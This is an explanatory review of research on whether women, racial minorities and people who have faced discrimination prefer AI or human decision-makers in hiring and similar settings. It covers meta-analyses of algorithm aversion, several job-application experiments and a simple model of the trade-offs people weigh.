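# When disadvantaged groups prefer AI decision-makers to humans, and why

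## What it means to prefer an AI decision-maker

Employers, banks, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use computer systems to make, or largely make, decisions about individuals, such as who gets an interview, a loan or a place on a treatment programme. Such a system is an AI decision-maker, whether it uses a fixed scoring rule, a statistical model trained on past cases or a large language model (the software behind chatbots). Since the mid-2010s, psychologists, economists and political scientists have asked people whether they would rather have a machine or a human decide, but most of this research treats the public as a single group.

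A smaller body of research asks whether disadvantaged groups prefer AI or human decision-makers. Disadvantaged groups are people who on average get worse treatment or outcomes in a given setting because of race, sex, income or a similar trait. They have a particular reason to compare the two. A woman who thinks a male manager will rate her lower because of her sex may see AI as a way to avoid his bias, or she may suspect that the AI was trained on decisions by managers like him. Her expectation that a decision-maker will treat her worse because of her group is called anticipated discrimination. Disadvantaged groups' preferences also matter for oversight, because an official who says that "the public" accepts or rejects an AI system may be relying on the majority's preferences, which the people most exposed to human bias may not share.

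### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human judge or adviser over an algorithm, even when the algorithm does as well or better. The standard reference is a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. According to *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), it found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it outperforms the human alternative. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give more weight to advice or decisions from an algorithm than to the same advice or decisions from a human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm.

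Several large reviews from 2025 compare the strength of the two tendencies. They express each result as Cohen's d, the average response to the AI minus the average response to the human, divided by the typical spread of responses. A negative number means people responded more favourably to the human. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants and found a small average effect of −0.15. If responses follow a bell curve, this puts the average response to the AI at roughly the 44th percentile of responses to the human. But individual results ranged from −2.04 to 1.53 and varied far more than chance would produce, so the average describes hardly any particular setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a similar average of −0.21 across two decades of consumer experiments. It also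 found smaller effects in more realistic studies and, in the most recent years, almost no aversion in people's judgments of competence and performance.

Much of the variation in results seems to come from the task. In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues sorted 442 results by whether people thought the AI was more capable than a human and whether they thought the decision needed to fit the individual. The average was 0.27 in the AI's favour where people saw the AI as more capable and individual treatment as unnecessary, and −0.50 everywhere else. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a typical case of appreciation, and job interviews and medical diagnoses as typical cases of aversion.

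Those last examples are close to the settings in which disadvantaged groups meet AI decision-makers. Li and colleagues also found that, holding other features constant, acceptance was lower by 0.34 when the AI acted with little or no human intervention instead of giving advice, by 0.20 when the task involved moral judgment (which they take to include courts and hiring), and by 0.23 when it involved sensitive personal data. A hiring or benefits system can easily have all of these features, and if the reductions add up, they total about 0.77, several times the overall average. Believing that the AI is more capable than a human raises acceptance by 0.48. So for people to prefer the AI because they fear human bias, that fear must often outweigh a strong initial reluctance to accept AI.

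The reviews disagree about robots. *AI aversion or appreciation?* finds more appreciation for physical robots than for disembodied algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues find that robots draw the most hostile responses. The reviews also include little evidence on language models. Only 37 of Li and colleagues' 287 results concern general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, though people accepted it somewhat more readily than specialised systems. Li and colleagues also estimate that acceptance rises by 0.02 a year, which would bring their average to zero in seven or eight years if nothing else changed.

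In recent studies of consequential decisions about people, participants still favor human decision-makers. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) presented ten scenarios, most involving serious risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries, and a strong majority in every country chose the human. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments with 7,651 participants that people see sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions as less fair when an algorithm makes them than when a human does.

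### Three claims inside "this group prefers AI"

A headline saying that women, or Black Americans, prefer AI can be based on different findings. One is a majority preference, in which more than half of the group chooses the AI. Another is a group difference, in which one group chooses or favours the AI more than another does, whatever the majority in either group prefers. A third is a conditional shift, in which members of the group favour the AI more when the human alternative looks more likely to be biased.

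Any of these can be true without the others. The invented figures below show the share of job applicants who would choose an AI evaluator, assuming that half of all applicants would otherwise get a female evaluator and half a male one.

| What holds | Women, if the human is a woman | Women, if the human is a man | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preference only | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
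| Group difference only | 40% | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Conditional shift only | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

An ordinary opinion poll would miss the pattern in the bottom row. It would show 30% of women and 30% of men in favour of the AI, suggesting that sex makes no difference, even though twice as many women choose the AI when the alternative is a man.

A majority can favour an AI for reasons unrelated to prejudice, so the preference alone does not establish a motive. In the experiment behind *Ruled by robots* (2024), over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for making decisions about redistribution, and concern about biased decisions did not drive that choice. Group differences are similarly ambiguous, and the best-known one counts against the idea that disadvantaged groups prefer AI. Across the surveys in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, the only persistent demographic difference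 was that men appeared to like algorithms more than women did.

The large reviews offer little evidence about disadvantaged groups. Li and colleagues found no systematic effect of sex, but they tested only whether results differed between studies with more and fewer women in the sample, which is a crude way to compare women with men. Their list of user characteristics doesn't include race or experience of discrimination. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, examined cultural cluster, gender and age in business settings, but not race.

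Of the three claims, the conditional shift comes closest to showing that people use AI to avoid bias. Testing it requires an experiment that varies the human evaluator. Typically, some participants get an in-group evaluator, who shares the relevant trait with them, and others get an out-group evaluator, who does not.

### Why the preference is always a comparison

People prefer an AI decision-maker to some alternative, which need not be a human official using their own judgment. In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) asked US parents about ways a school might allocate scarce resources, comparing a predictive algorithm with administrative rules, lotteries, petitions from the families concerned and professional judgment. A parent might reasonably rank the algorithm above the lottery and below the professional. Procedures that combine humans and algorithms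 complicate the comparison further. When Chen and colleagues had a human review the algorithm's recommendation, the fairness gap disappeared for White and for conservative participants, even when the review was minimal, but it only narrowed for Black liberals.

How people judge one kind of decision-maker can depend on whether they have just thought about the other. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring by AI and by human recruiters, and randomised the order of the questions. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who considered the AI first worried more about human recruiters, and people who considered the humans first worried less about the AI. Both effects favoured the AI,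 which Stoeckel points out in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* can happen even if the AI system is still biased.

A simple sum makes the structure of the comparison easier to see. It is an illustration, and nobody supposes that people carry it out in their heads. A person picks the AI when

(sA − dA) > (sH − dH) + v

Here s is the chance of a good outcome, in percentage points, that the person would expect if there were no bias, and d is the loss they expect from discrimination. A and H stand for the AI and the human, and v is the value the person places on having a human judge them, whatever the outcome.

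Suppose someone expects a 60% chance of a favorable decision from either an AI or a human, before accounting for bias. She expects to lose 5 points to bias in the AI, and having a human judge is worth 10 points to her. If the human evaluator is from an out-group, she expects to lose 20 points to discrimination. The AI then scores 60 − 5 = 55 and the human 60 − 20 + 10 = 50, so she chooses the AI. If the evaluator is from her in-group, she expects to lose only 5 points, so the human scores 60 − 5 + 10 = 65. She then chooses the human, although her opinion of the AI hasn't changed and it still scores 55.

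Rearranging the terms gives the condition dH − dA > v + (sH − sA). When the two decision-makers are equally good before bias, the person switches to the AI only if she expects the human's bias to harm her more than the AI's by a margin larger than v. With the numbers above, that happens once dH passes 15. A person can therefore expect real discrimination from a human, say 12 points, and still choose the human. Doubts about the AI can also remove her preference for it. If she thinks the developers trained the AI on the decisions of biased managers and raises dA from 5 to 12, the AI's score drops to 48 and she stays with the out-group evaluator, who scores 50.

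Some evidence supports treating the choice as a trade of this sort. In the three experiments in *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), 841 participants weighed control over a decision against better outcomes when choosing between an algorithm and a human, in financial and romantic contexts. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists agency and control first among the internal sources of aversion, which would mostly enter the sum as v. Information can change the s terms. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that people feel more positive about an AI's ethical advice once they see how good it can be.

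A single choice shows only which side of the inequality is larger. To learn why, a researcher has to change one term while holding the others constant, which is difficult. Replacing a male evaluator with a female one is meant to change only dH, but a woman might also expect another woman to understand her career better (a higher sH), or simply like being assessed by her (a higher v).

### Belonging to a group and having faced discrimination

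Researchers in this field sometimes record which group a person belongs to and sometimes ask whether the person has experienced discrimination. The two overlap, but they are different variables, so a result about one can't be taken as a result about the other.

Suppose that 30 in 100 members of a disadvantaged group expect to lose 20 points to an official's bias, while the other 70 expect to lose 5. Outside the group, only 10 in 100 expect to lose 20. If the remaining values from the sum are the same for everyone, 30% of the group chooses the AI, compared with 10% of everyone else. A study that records only group membership would find a modest gap and a group that mostly prefers humans. If it also recorded expectations, it would find that everyone who expects to lose 20 points chooses the AI, whether or not they belong to the group.

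The discrimination people expect can also differ from what they have experienced. Someone who has never faced discrimination may expect it because of what happened to relatives. And someone an agency has treated badly may expect no better from the software the agency buys, so dA rises together with dH. If both stand at 20, the scores are 40 for the AI and 50 for the human, and the bad experience has not made the person any more inclined to prefer the AI. People who have faced discrimination could in this way end up trusting AI less than anyone else does. Stoeckel and colleagues avoided part of the problem by asking respondents directly about the discrimination they themselves expected, though that alone does not show whether disadvantaged groups answer differently.

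Researchers can assign evaluators at random, but they cannot assign people a history of discrimination. People who report such a history may also differ from others in income, age, schooling or general trust in institutions, and any of these might explain their view of AI.

### How researchers measure the preference

In a paid choice, participants pick who will make a decision that affects their actual earnings, which gives them a reason to choose as they really would. But the setting is artificial, since the sums are usually small and losing a few dollars in a laboratory is not much like losing a job. Li and colleagues found acceptance of AI 0.36 higher in studies that offered extra rewards, usually for performance or accuracy, so paid experiments may produce results more favorable to AI than unpaid ones.

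Researchers can ask people about hypothetical choices in settings that no experimenter could stage. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* asks readers to imagine applying for a car loan and choosing whether an employee or an algorithm should assess them. Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, used large surveys of this kind and varied the stakes, as well as which decision-maker was more accurate, faster or cheaper. Such surveys are good at showing which conditions change people's choices, but they are weaker evidence of how many would choose the AI in practice, because a wrong answer has no consequences for the respondent.

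Ratings measure how fair, trustworthy or acceptable people find a decision-maker, often without asking them to choose one, and they can differ from behaviour. In *Ruled by robots*, most participants chose the algorithm, yet participants rated the decisions that humans made more favourably. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated a language-model chatbot as a more rational and trustworthy adviser than a human, but their donations of real money did not differ by adviser. Preferences also depend on whether people have anything at stake. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but show no significant preference when they merely evaluate it as bystanders, as most respondents would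 in a poll of the general public about welfare algorithms.

A conjoint experiment breaks a choice into features and varies them all at once. A researcher might describe two benefit offices side by side, each with a decision-maker (a caseworker or an AI), an error rate (5% or 15%), a waiting time (two days or two weeks) and a right of appeal (yes or no). Respondents see several such pairs and pick the office they would rather deal with in each. Because a computer draws each feature independently at random, the researcher can isolate the effect of each. If respondents pick 46% of the offices with an AI and 54% of those with a caseworker, then replacing the caseworker with an AI lowers support for an office by eight percentage points, averaged over the other features. To look for a conditional shift, the researcher can split "caseworker" into one of the respondent's own race and one of another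 race, and see whether the AI does better against the second.

Conjoint results such as that eight-point figure are a better measure of how much a feature affects people's choices than of what most people want. Suppose two-thirds of respondents slightly prefer AI, but act on that preference only when the options are otherwise tied, while the other third reject AI whatever else is on offer. The average effect would count against AI, even though AI would win two to one in a choice between otherwise identical offices.

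Real behaviour, such as applying for a job or opting for an automated assessment, is arguably the best evidence of what people do when the outcome matters to them, but only 7 of the 287 results in Li and colleagues' review come from real-world settings. Behaviour can also reflect motives other than a preference for AI decisions. A candidate may take an AI interview because a slot is available at ten in the evening. She may also know that a human recruiter will read the transcript and make the decision, in which case she has chosen an AI interviewer but not an AI decision-maker.

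## Women choosing who evaluates a job application

Pethig and Kroenung directly tested the conditional shift in three experiments, published in 2023, on whether American women would rather have an algorithm or a human evaluate them. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly varied whether the human evaluator was a man or a woman. Participants learned very little about the algorithm, so their choices reflect what they expected of algorithms in general.

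### An algorithm against a man or a woman

Only one of the experiments put money at stake. Pethig and Kroenung asked unemployed people who were looking for work for details such as their age, education, last job and caring duties. Each participant then chose whether an algorithm or a human research assistant would use these details to estimate their chance of finding work within six months. They stood to earn $0.50 if their evaluator rated their chances above those of another, randomly matched participant, so they had a small reason to pick whichever evaluator they thought would favour them. (In the end the researchers evaluated nobody and paid everyone the bonus.)

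Among the 76 women, 66% of those offered a male research assistant chose the algorithm, compared with 39% of those offered a female one. If the assistant's sex made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in fifty. The sample is too small to estimate the gap precisely, and a true gap of anywhere from about 5 to 50 points would fit the data.

The hypothetical experiments had larger samples. In the dream-job experiment, participants imagined losing their job in the pandemic and applying for the job they had always wanted, at a company that lets applicants choose their evaluator. In the internal-application experiment, they imagined applying for a role in a new unit of their own company, and rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) through 4 (indifferent) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

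| Experiment | Women, male evaluator | Women, female evaluator | Men, female evaluator | Men, male evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid choice (76 women, 42 men) | 66% | 39% | 71% | 60% |
| Dream job (164 women, 226 men) | 46% | 25% | 36% | 26% |
| Internal application (288 women, 311 men), mean on 7-point scale | 3.52 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.66 |

Women leaned further towards the algorithm in all three experiments when the human was a man, though the shift on the 7-point scale was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0498). Of the six groups of women in the table, only those in the paid experiment who faced a male assistant chose the algorithm by a majority. In the dream-job experiment, most women offered a male evaluator chose him.

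The algorithm may have been more popular in the paid experiment because the evaluator there had to make a forecast from a few facts, which people tend to see as a task for algorithms. The payment may also have mattered, since Li and colleagues' review found that people accepted AI more in studies that offered rewards.

The men's results make the findings harder to interpret. In the paid experiment, men chose the algorithm at least as often as women did, and most men chose it whether the human evaluator was a man or a woman. In all three experiments, men also favoured the algorithm more when the human was a woman than when the human was a man, by 11 points, 10 points and 0.35 scale points. None of these shifts is significant at the 5% level, and all are smaller than the women's. However, a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily explain the difference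 between women's and men's shifts in each experiment. The results therefore fit both the idea that women expect men to discriminate against them and a more general tendency to expect better treatment from an evaluator of one's own sex.

The samples also limit what the experiments can show. The paid experiment included only white, non-Hispanic Americans, and the research assistant was always white. This kept race from complicating the comparison, but the result may not hold for Black or Hispanic women, who would share a white female evaluator's sex but not her race. Pethig and Kroenung also dropped participants who could not correctly report the evaluator's sex at the end. In the dream-job experiment, 306 people failed at least one of two such checks. The results therefore describe people who noticed the evaluator's sex and were presumably the most likely to react to it, whereas many real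 applicants never find out who reads their application.

Pethig and Kroenung attribute this to women seeing an algorithm as more objective than a man. In the internal-application experiment, participants rated how objective both evaluators were. On average, women rated the algorithm 0.60 points more objective than a male manager and 0.27 points less objective than a female one, a difference of 0.87. For each additional point in the algorithm's objectivity relative to the manager's, preference for the algorithm was 0.33 points higher. Multiplying the two gives 0.28, so perceived objectivity would account for a little over half of the 0.50-point shift.

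This is weak support for the explanation. The 0.87-point difference was not significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.061). The lower end of the confidence interval for the indirect effect was barely above zero, and the researchers used a 94% interval instead of the standard 95%. Men also showed nearly the same pattern as women. Finally, participants rated objectivity after stating their preference, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

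### Whether the preference changes who applies

Employers seldom let applicants choose who evaluates them, but they can tell applicants that AI will assess them, and this may change who applies. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) tested this by advertising a real web developer job on US job sites between November 2021 and February 2022. About three-quarters of the 726 people who expressed interest were men.

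All 726 applicants received an invitation to a written online interview with five standard questions, such as what motivates them to achieve results. A randomly chosen group read that AI software would evaluate their answers, and the rest read that an in-person hiring team would. Everything else about the process was the same. The software was a commercial recruitment tool that uses machine learning to score written answers for personality, work-related traits and fit for the job.

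Among women, 52% completed the interview when they expected a human team to evaluate them, and about 69% did when they expected AI to. Among men, completion fell from 60% to about 48%. AI evaluation therefore raised women's completion relative to men's by about 30 percentage points, or 27 after adjusting for qualifications and other characteristics. About two-fifths of that change came from the drop in men's completion. Avery and colleagues found no sign that the people who finished were less qualified.

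This is better evidence about behaviour than any of Pethig and Kroenung's experiments, because the candidates were seeking an actual job. But the sample of women was fairly small, with about 170 candidates, 98 of whom finished. Women made up 22% of those who completed the interview under human evaluation and 29% under AI evaluation, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The experiment was not designed to study race, but an exploratory analysis found a similar pattern, with candidates from racial minorities more likely to finish under AI evaluation and white candidates less likely.

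To find out why women responded as they did, Avery and colleagues surveyed 129 other people in the US technology workforce about the same vacancy. Women were 12 points more likely to expect bias from a human team than from AI (p = 0.05), while men expected about the same from both. Both women and men thought that AI evaluation meant more competitors, and neither group thought it indicated much about the job's pay or status. In a further sample of 124 people outside technology, women also expected more bias from humans.

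The researchers then checked whether these expectations could have affected who finished the interview. If fear of bias makes the most worried women drop out, those who finish should be about equally worried whichever evaluator they faced. The women who finished did report similar levels of concern in the two groups. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect. It compares different people in two surveys, and finding no difference among 98 women does not show that there was none. Avery and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

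Their other field experiment tested how employers respond. They paid 507 people working in the US technology sector, most of whom had a role in hiring, to each rate four of the applicants from 0 to 100. When evaluators saw applicants' first names, they gave men an average of 74.5 and women 71.6. The gap disappeared when the researchers removed the names, and shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.1 points when evaluators saw the names together with the AI's scores, which were similar for men and women. The AI's scores were only advice, because the human evaluators still set the final ratings.

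Combining the two experiments, Avery and colleagues estimate that using AI raised women's representation by 30% at the median of applicants' ratings and by 160% at the 90th percentile. The claim that AI can more than double the share of women among top applicants comes from the larger figure. That figure combines a change in who applied with a change in how human evaluators rated them, so it isn't a measure of what women prefer. It also depends on the tool scoring men and women alike, which not every hiring system does.

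### When the evaluator is a language model

A newer experiment found that AI evaluation put women off. Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, recruited 1,191 UK residents, about half of them women, for a simulated job competition. Participants added two-digit numbers under a time limit, then wrote a short application describing their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. The AI decision-maker, GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, scored the applications from 1 to 10, as did human participants acting as employers.

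Each candidate decided whether to apply under four arrangements. Candidates who applied received £16 if the evaluator ranked them first in a group of four, and nothing otherwise. Those who stayed out received £4. Someone who cares only about average winnings should apply if their chance of coming first is above 4/16, or 25%, which is the average chance in a group of four. A cautious person of average ability would therefore stay out, and about two-thirds of candidates did.

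| Who sets the final score | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 33.4% | 33.1% |
| Human, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, with the human's score as advice | 29.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Replacing the human with GPT-4o cut applications by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 among men, and both falls are statistically significant. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe the effect as stronger for women, but the 1.4-point difference between the sexes is small enough that it could be due to chance. The firmer conclusion is that evaluation by a language model discouraged women from applying, on average.

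Keeping a human involved only partly restored women's willingness to apply. When GPT-4o had the final say after receiving a human's score, women's applications were significantly lower than under human evaluation. When the human had the final say, they were 2.4 points lower, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.175). These results are relevant to the European Union's AI Act, which classes AI hiring systems as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. A law can require human involvement without specifying whether the human decides or only advises, and applicants may care about the difference.

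AI evaluation mostly deterred people who dislike competition. Earlier in the session, participants had chosen between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a tournament in which only the best of four earned anything. Among women who avoided the tournament, the application rate fell from 23.4% under human evaluation to 19.2% under GPT-4o. Men who avoided it reacted similarly, while men who entered it applied at nearly the same rate under either evaluator.

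Many women avoided an evaluator that would have treated them well. GPT-4o gave women's applications an average of about 6.2 out of 10 and men's about 4.8, whereas the human evaluators gave both about 6.7. Women who avoided the tournament expected 5.9 from GPT-4o and received 6.2, though their advantage over men was only marginally significant in the paper's tests. So a group's reluctance to face an AI decision-maker is not good evidence that the AI treats the group badly.

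### Why the two application experiments disagree

The kind of work is probably an important part of the answer. Technology is male-dominated, the women surveyed expected human bias there, and Avery and colleagues' evaluators did mark women down. In the UK experiment, women and men applied equally often under human evaluation and received almost identical scores from the humans. If women did not expect much discrimination from the human evaluators, they had little to gain by switching to AI, and any dislike of AI would outweigh that gain, as the sum in the previous section predicts when dH is small.

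People may also picture different human evaluators. A web developer who is told about an "in-person hiring team" may well imagine mostly men, and Pethig and Kroenung's results suggest that this would make AI more attractive to women. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schulte Steinberg and Hohenberger in which people generally preferred a female human evaluator to AI, so the imagined evaluator's gender could matter a good deal.

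The UK experiment also made competition much more explicit. Candidates knew they had exactly three rivals and that applying meant giving up a guaranteed £4. For Avery and colleagues' candidates, applying took little more than the time to answer five questions, and nobody told them how many others they were competing with. People who already dislike competing may be more willing to drop out when AI adds to the uncertainty.

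Applicants may expect specialist recruitment software and a general-purpose chatbot to look for different things. Some experiments took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and others after it, so a change in public attitudes could be mistaken for a difference between types of AI. Each American candidate heard about only one arrangement, while the UK participants considered all four, which draws attention to the contrast between human and AI. Irlenbusch and colleagues also point out that when a real employer uses AI, candidates may infer something about the organisation as well as the evaluation.

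No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so the explanation based on expected human bias is plausible but untested. For now, Avery and colleagues' result is the better guide to technology jobs where specialist software evaluates applications. The UK result suggests that this finding may not carry over to language models or to work where women expect fair treatment from humans.

### Whether the evaluator knows the applicant's sex

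The UK researchers tested only one of these differences, whether evaluators would see a candidate's sex. They told half of the candidates that evaluators would see it and the other half that they would not. Disclosure had no significant effect on applications under any arrangement. But the confidence intervals for women run from about −7 to +9 points, so the effect could still be larger than the 4.6-point fall that GPT-4o caused.

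An earlier experiment found that people do care whether an algorithm uses a person's sex. In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), 744 Americans acting as workers solved pattern puzzles, counted zeros in grids and then did a "job task" that mixed the two. Each worker chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker, and earned an extra 50 pence if hired. Although *Management Science* published the work in 2026, the algorithm was a simple statistical formula trained on data from at least 200 workers, not a language model.

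When the formula used sex, 47% of workers chose it over the manager. When it ignored sex, 59% did, although the manager still knew each worker's sex. These figures combine men and women, so the increase shows a preference for sex-blind algorithms among workers as a whole, not one specific to women. News coverage from Northeastern University, *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*, similarly reports that applicants see AI screening as fairer when it is blind to race or sex.

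The formula that used sex in fact favoured women. It predicted a worker's score on the job task as

0.33 × (puzzles solved) + 0.39 × (grids counted correctly) − 0.35 if male + 2.6

Suppose a woman and a man each get eight puzzles and eight grids right. The algorithm predicts a score of 8.36 for her and 8.01 for him, so it hires her. He would need one more correct grid to move just ahead of her, as one more puzzle would leave him just behind. The formula subtracted points from men because women in the training data had done better on the job task than men with the same earlier scores, so making the algorithm ignore sex removed an advantage for women. The managers, who each saw the records of 20 workers, also favoured women, but less strongly.

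Most workers did not know the algorithm's formula, because Dargnies and colleagues showed it to only one group. Seeing it did not make workers more likely to choose the algorithm. Women who thought that managers favoured women more than the algorithm did were more likely to choose the manager, and men reasoned in the same self-interested way. Irlenbusch and colleagues describe a related 2025 experiment by Ip, in which knowing that a hiring algorithm might be biased deterred qualified women from applying, and using an algorithm that ignored sex reversed this effect.

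If women prefer an AI evaluator because it doesn't know their sex, a human evaluator who doesn't know it could have the same appeal. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with human recruiters and no AI. American participants took a coding test and decided whether to apply with a résumé that showed their sex and age or with one that hid both. Women were more willing to apply when the résumé hid these details, while men were equally willing with either résumé. The women had reason to be wary, since recruiters who saw candidates' sex were less likely to hire a woman than another candidate with the same résumé.

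However, rejection reduced women's willingness to apply again by more when the recruiter had not known their sex. A woman rejected by a recruiter who knew her sex can blame prejudice, but one who applied with her sex hidden is more likely to conclude that she isn't good enough. AI evaluation might discourage rejected women in the same way if they regard it as unbiased. Avery and colleagues' experiment could not detect this, because it measured only whether candidates completed one application.

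Behaviour outside the laboratory is less clear-cut. Boring and colleagues also examined about 1.3 million applications through a French public employment service in 2014 and 2015, where candidates could choose whether recruiters saw their name. Only about 20% agreed to reveal it, but among people applying for the same job, women were about two percentage points more likely than men to do so.

### Perceived discrimination after losing out

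Apart from Boring and colleagues' work on rejection, these experiments concern choices people make before they know the outcome. Ruebeck (2022), in *Reducing perceptions of discrimination*, registered a trial of what people think afterwards, with 3,600 planned participants. Workers took spelling, grammar and science quizzes, and an evaluator then assigned them to an easier, lower-paid proofreading task or a harder, better-paid one. The evaluator was a manager who knew their race and sex, a manager who did not, or an algorithm that used only quiz scores and education. The pre-analysis plan called for all the managers to be white men, to resemble a typical scientific or technical workplace.

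In the trial, researchers asked workers who ended up with the lower-paid task what would have had to be different about their profile for them to get a better result. They counted any mention of race, sex or bias as perceived discrimination. *Reducing perceptions of discrimination (follow-up to AEARCTR-0009592)* (2023), the plan for a follow-up, reports that among women and men from racial minorities, about 40% perceived discrimination by the manager who knew their race and sex, compared with about 20% for the algorithm.

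The algorithm roughly halved perceived discrimination but did not eliminate it, even though it used neither race nor sex. Some workers had seen that the people it promoted earlier were mostly white men. They may have misunderstood how the algorithm worked, or they may have reasoned, correctly, that an algorithm can disadvantage a group without using data on who belongs to it. Ruebeck (2023) registered a follow-up to separate these explanations. It tests workers' understanding and adds an algorithm that does use race and sex. The registry lists it as completed but links to no results.

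Perceived discrimination can affect workers' behavior. According to Boring and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Ruebeck found that women who believed there was more discrimination in promotion decisions demanded higher wages to keep working. The paper also reportedly found that workers who perceived discrimination performed worse and were less engaged in the task.

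## Job seekers and workers who have faced discrimination

The experiments on women grouped people by sex, regardless of whether they had faced discrimination. Other researchers ask people whether they have faced discrimination at work, then test how they react when an algorithm judges them. In the two experiments that directly compared past discrimination, sex and ethnicity as predictors, only past discrimination predicted how people reacted. But people who had faced discrimination mostly disliked the algorithm less than others did, and did not clearly prefer it to a human.

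### Digital interviews

Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023), in *&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;*, ran two experiments on video interviews that applicants record alone. In the first, 209 American job seekers believed they were testing a corporation's hiring process and recorded answers to three ordinary interview questions. The recordings never left their computers. Participants read that either a machine-learning algorithm or a company representative would decide whether they reached the final interview. They then rated the fairness of the process and the company's attractiveness as an employer on 5-point scales. The second experiment repeated this with 302 British adults and a manager as the human evaluator.

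The American participants rated statements about whether they had faced discrimination at work for any reason, including age, sex and ethnic background. The British participants answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether an employer had ever unfairly refused to hire them, and said yes to about two on average.

The table shows how many points lower or higher participants rated the process or company when an algorithm made the decision. "Little" and "much" discrimination mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

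| Rating | Everyone | Little past discrimination | Much past discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, US | −0.31 | −0.65 | 0.01 |
| Attractiveness, US | −0.33 | −0.57 | −0.08 |
| Fairness, UK | −0.53 | −0.78 | −0.24 |
| Attractiveness, UK | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.05 |

On average, participants in both countries disliked algorithmic evaluation. The dislike was strong among those who reported little discrimination and statistically indistinguishable from zero among those who reported a lot. Koch-Bayram and colleagues describe the second group as indifferent between the algorithm and the human. That description fits three of the four rows, but the British fairness result is less clear. The data fit a true gap anywhere from about −0.54 to 0.06, so those participants may well still have mildly disliked the algorithm.

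If the trend is a straight line, a British participant who said yes to all five questions would rate the algorithm and the manager about equally, and an American who reported the most discrimination the scale allows would rate the algorithm almost half a point fairer than the human. But few people report that much discrimination, and the estimate is too imprecise to show a preference.

According to the published coefficients, Americans who had faced much discrimination rated the human process about 0.47 points less fair than those who had faced little, and the algorithmic process only about 0.19 points fairer. The British figures are 0.41 and 0.15. So the gap between the two ratings closed mainly because people who had faced discrimination thought less of human evaluation. In the sum from the first section, their dH was higher and their dA was about the same as other people's.

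Koch-Bayram and colleagues expected people who had faced discrimination to see the algorithm, relative to a human, as less biased and more accurate than other participants did. They found no such difference, which fits this account badly. Past discrimination did affect how consistent and ethical people thought the process was, but the study measured each of these judgments with only one survey question.

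### Telling applicants that the process prevents bias

In the British experiment, explaining the company's choice of evaluator did not significantly change ratings of fairness or attractiveness. Half of the participants read that the company had chosen its evaluator because it "prevents biases and prejudices" and allows objective decisions. People who had faced discrimination responded no more to this message than others did.

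Participants did notice the message, since those who read it agreed more strongly that the company wanted to prevent bias (3.75 versus 3.44 on the 5-point scale). But learning that the evaluator was an algorithm increased that agreement slightly more than the message did. Many participants apparently assumed that companies use algorithms to avoid bias, but still thought the process was less fair.

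The main tests behind this null result combined participants who read the message about an algorithm with those who read it about an experienced manager. They show that a general assurance of objectivity did little, but they do not directly test whether people who have faced discrimination view an algorithm more favorably when an employer says that it prevents bias. Hunkenschroer and Lütge (2021), in *AIRES 2021 Research Conference*, did find an effect in a study of 404 people. They made some participants aware that AI interviews could reduce human bias, and this changed how fair those participants thought the interviews were. An explanation of how human bias arises may be more persuasive than one sentence from an employer, which applicants could easily take for boilerplate.

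### Experience compared with group membership

Koch-Bayram and colleagues also tested whether reactions to the algorithm varied with sex, ethnicity, education or age. Only age made a difference, and only in Britain, where younger participants disliked the algorithm more. The effect of past discrimination remained when the researchers controlled for all four characteristics.

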